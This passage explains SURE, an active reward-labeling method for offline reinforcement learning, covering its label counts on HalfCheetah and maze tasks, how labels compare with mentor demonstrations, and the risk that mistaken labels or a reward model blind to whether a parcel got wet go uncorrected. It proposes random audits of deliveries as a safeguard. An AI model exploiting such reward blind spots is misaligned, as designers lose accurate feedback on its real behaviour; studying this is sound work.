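In a smaller task with two rooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of distinct states. The label counts are still substantial. HalfCheetah's dataset has 200,000 transitions, so 0.71% is about 1,400 labels if nearly every state is distinct. SURE also kept its advantage over random choice when Zhang and colleagues replaced implicit Q-learning with conservative Q-learning or TD3+BC.

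Choosing the most uncertain transitions works poorly in mazes because many of them are in places a good policy would never visit. Choosing only by where a transition leads relies on value estimates that may be wrong. On HalfCheetah, that rule needed almost six times as many labels as SURE.

Labels and mentors recover different parts of the lost capability. Labels can identify which recorded routes are good, but they don't change the first term of the bound because they add no new routes to the data. A mentor can add missing routes by demonstrating them, though this doesn't correct the reward.

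SURE also assumes that each label is the true reward. The labels in the experiments came from the benchmark, but human labelers make mistakes and may approve of things the designers don't want. SURE rarely requests labels where the reward model's uncertainty is low, even if it is low only because the model's features leave out whether a parcel got wet. Designers could therefore reserve some labels for randomly chosen deliveries by the current policy, regardless of this uncertainty. If a tenth of the policy's deliveries leave a parcel wet, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.
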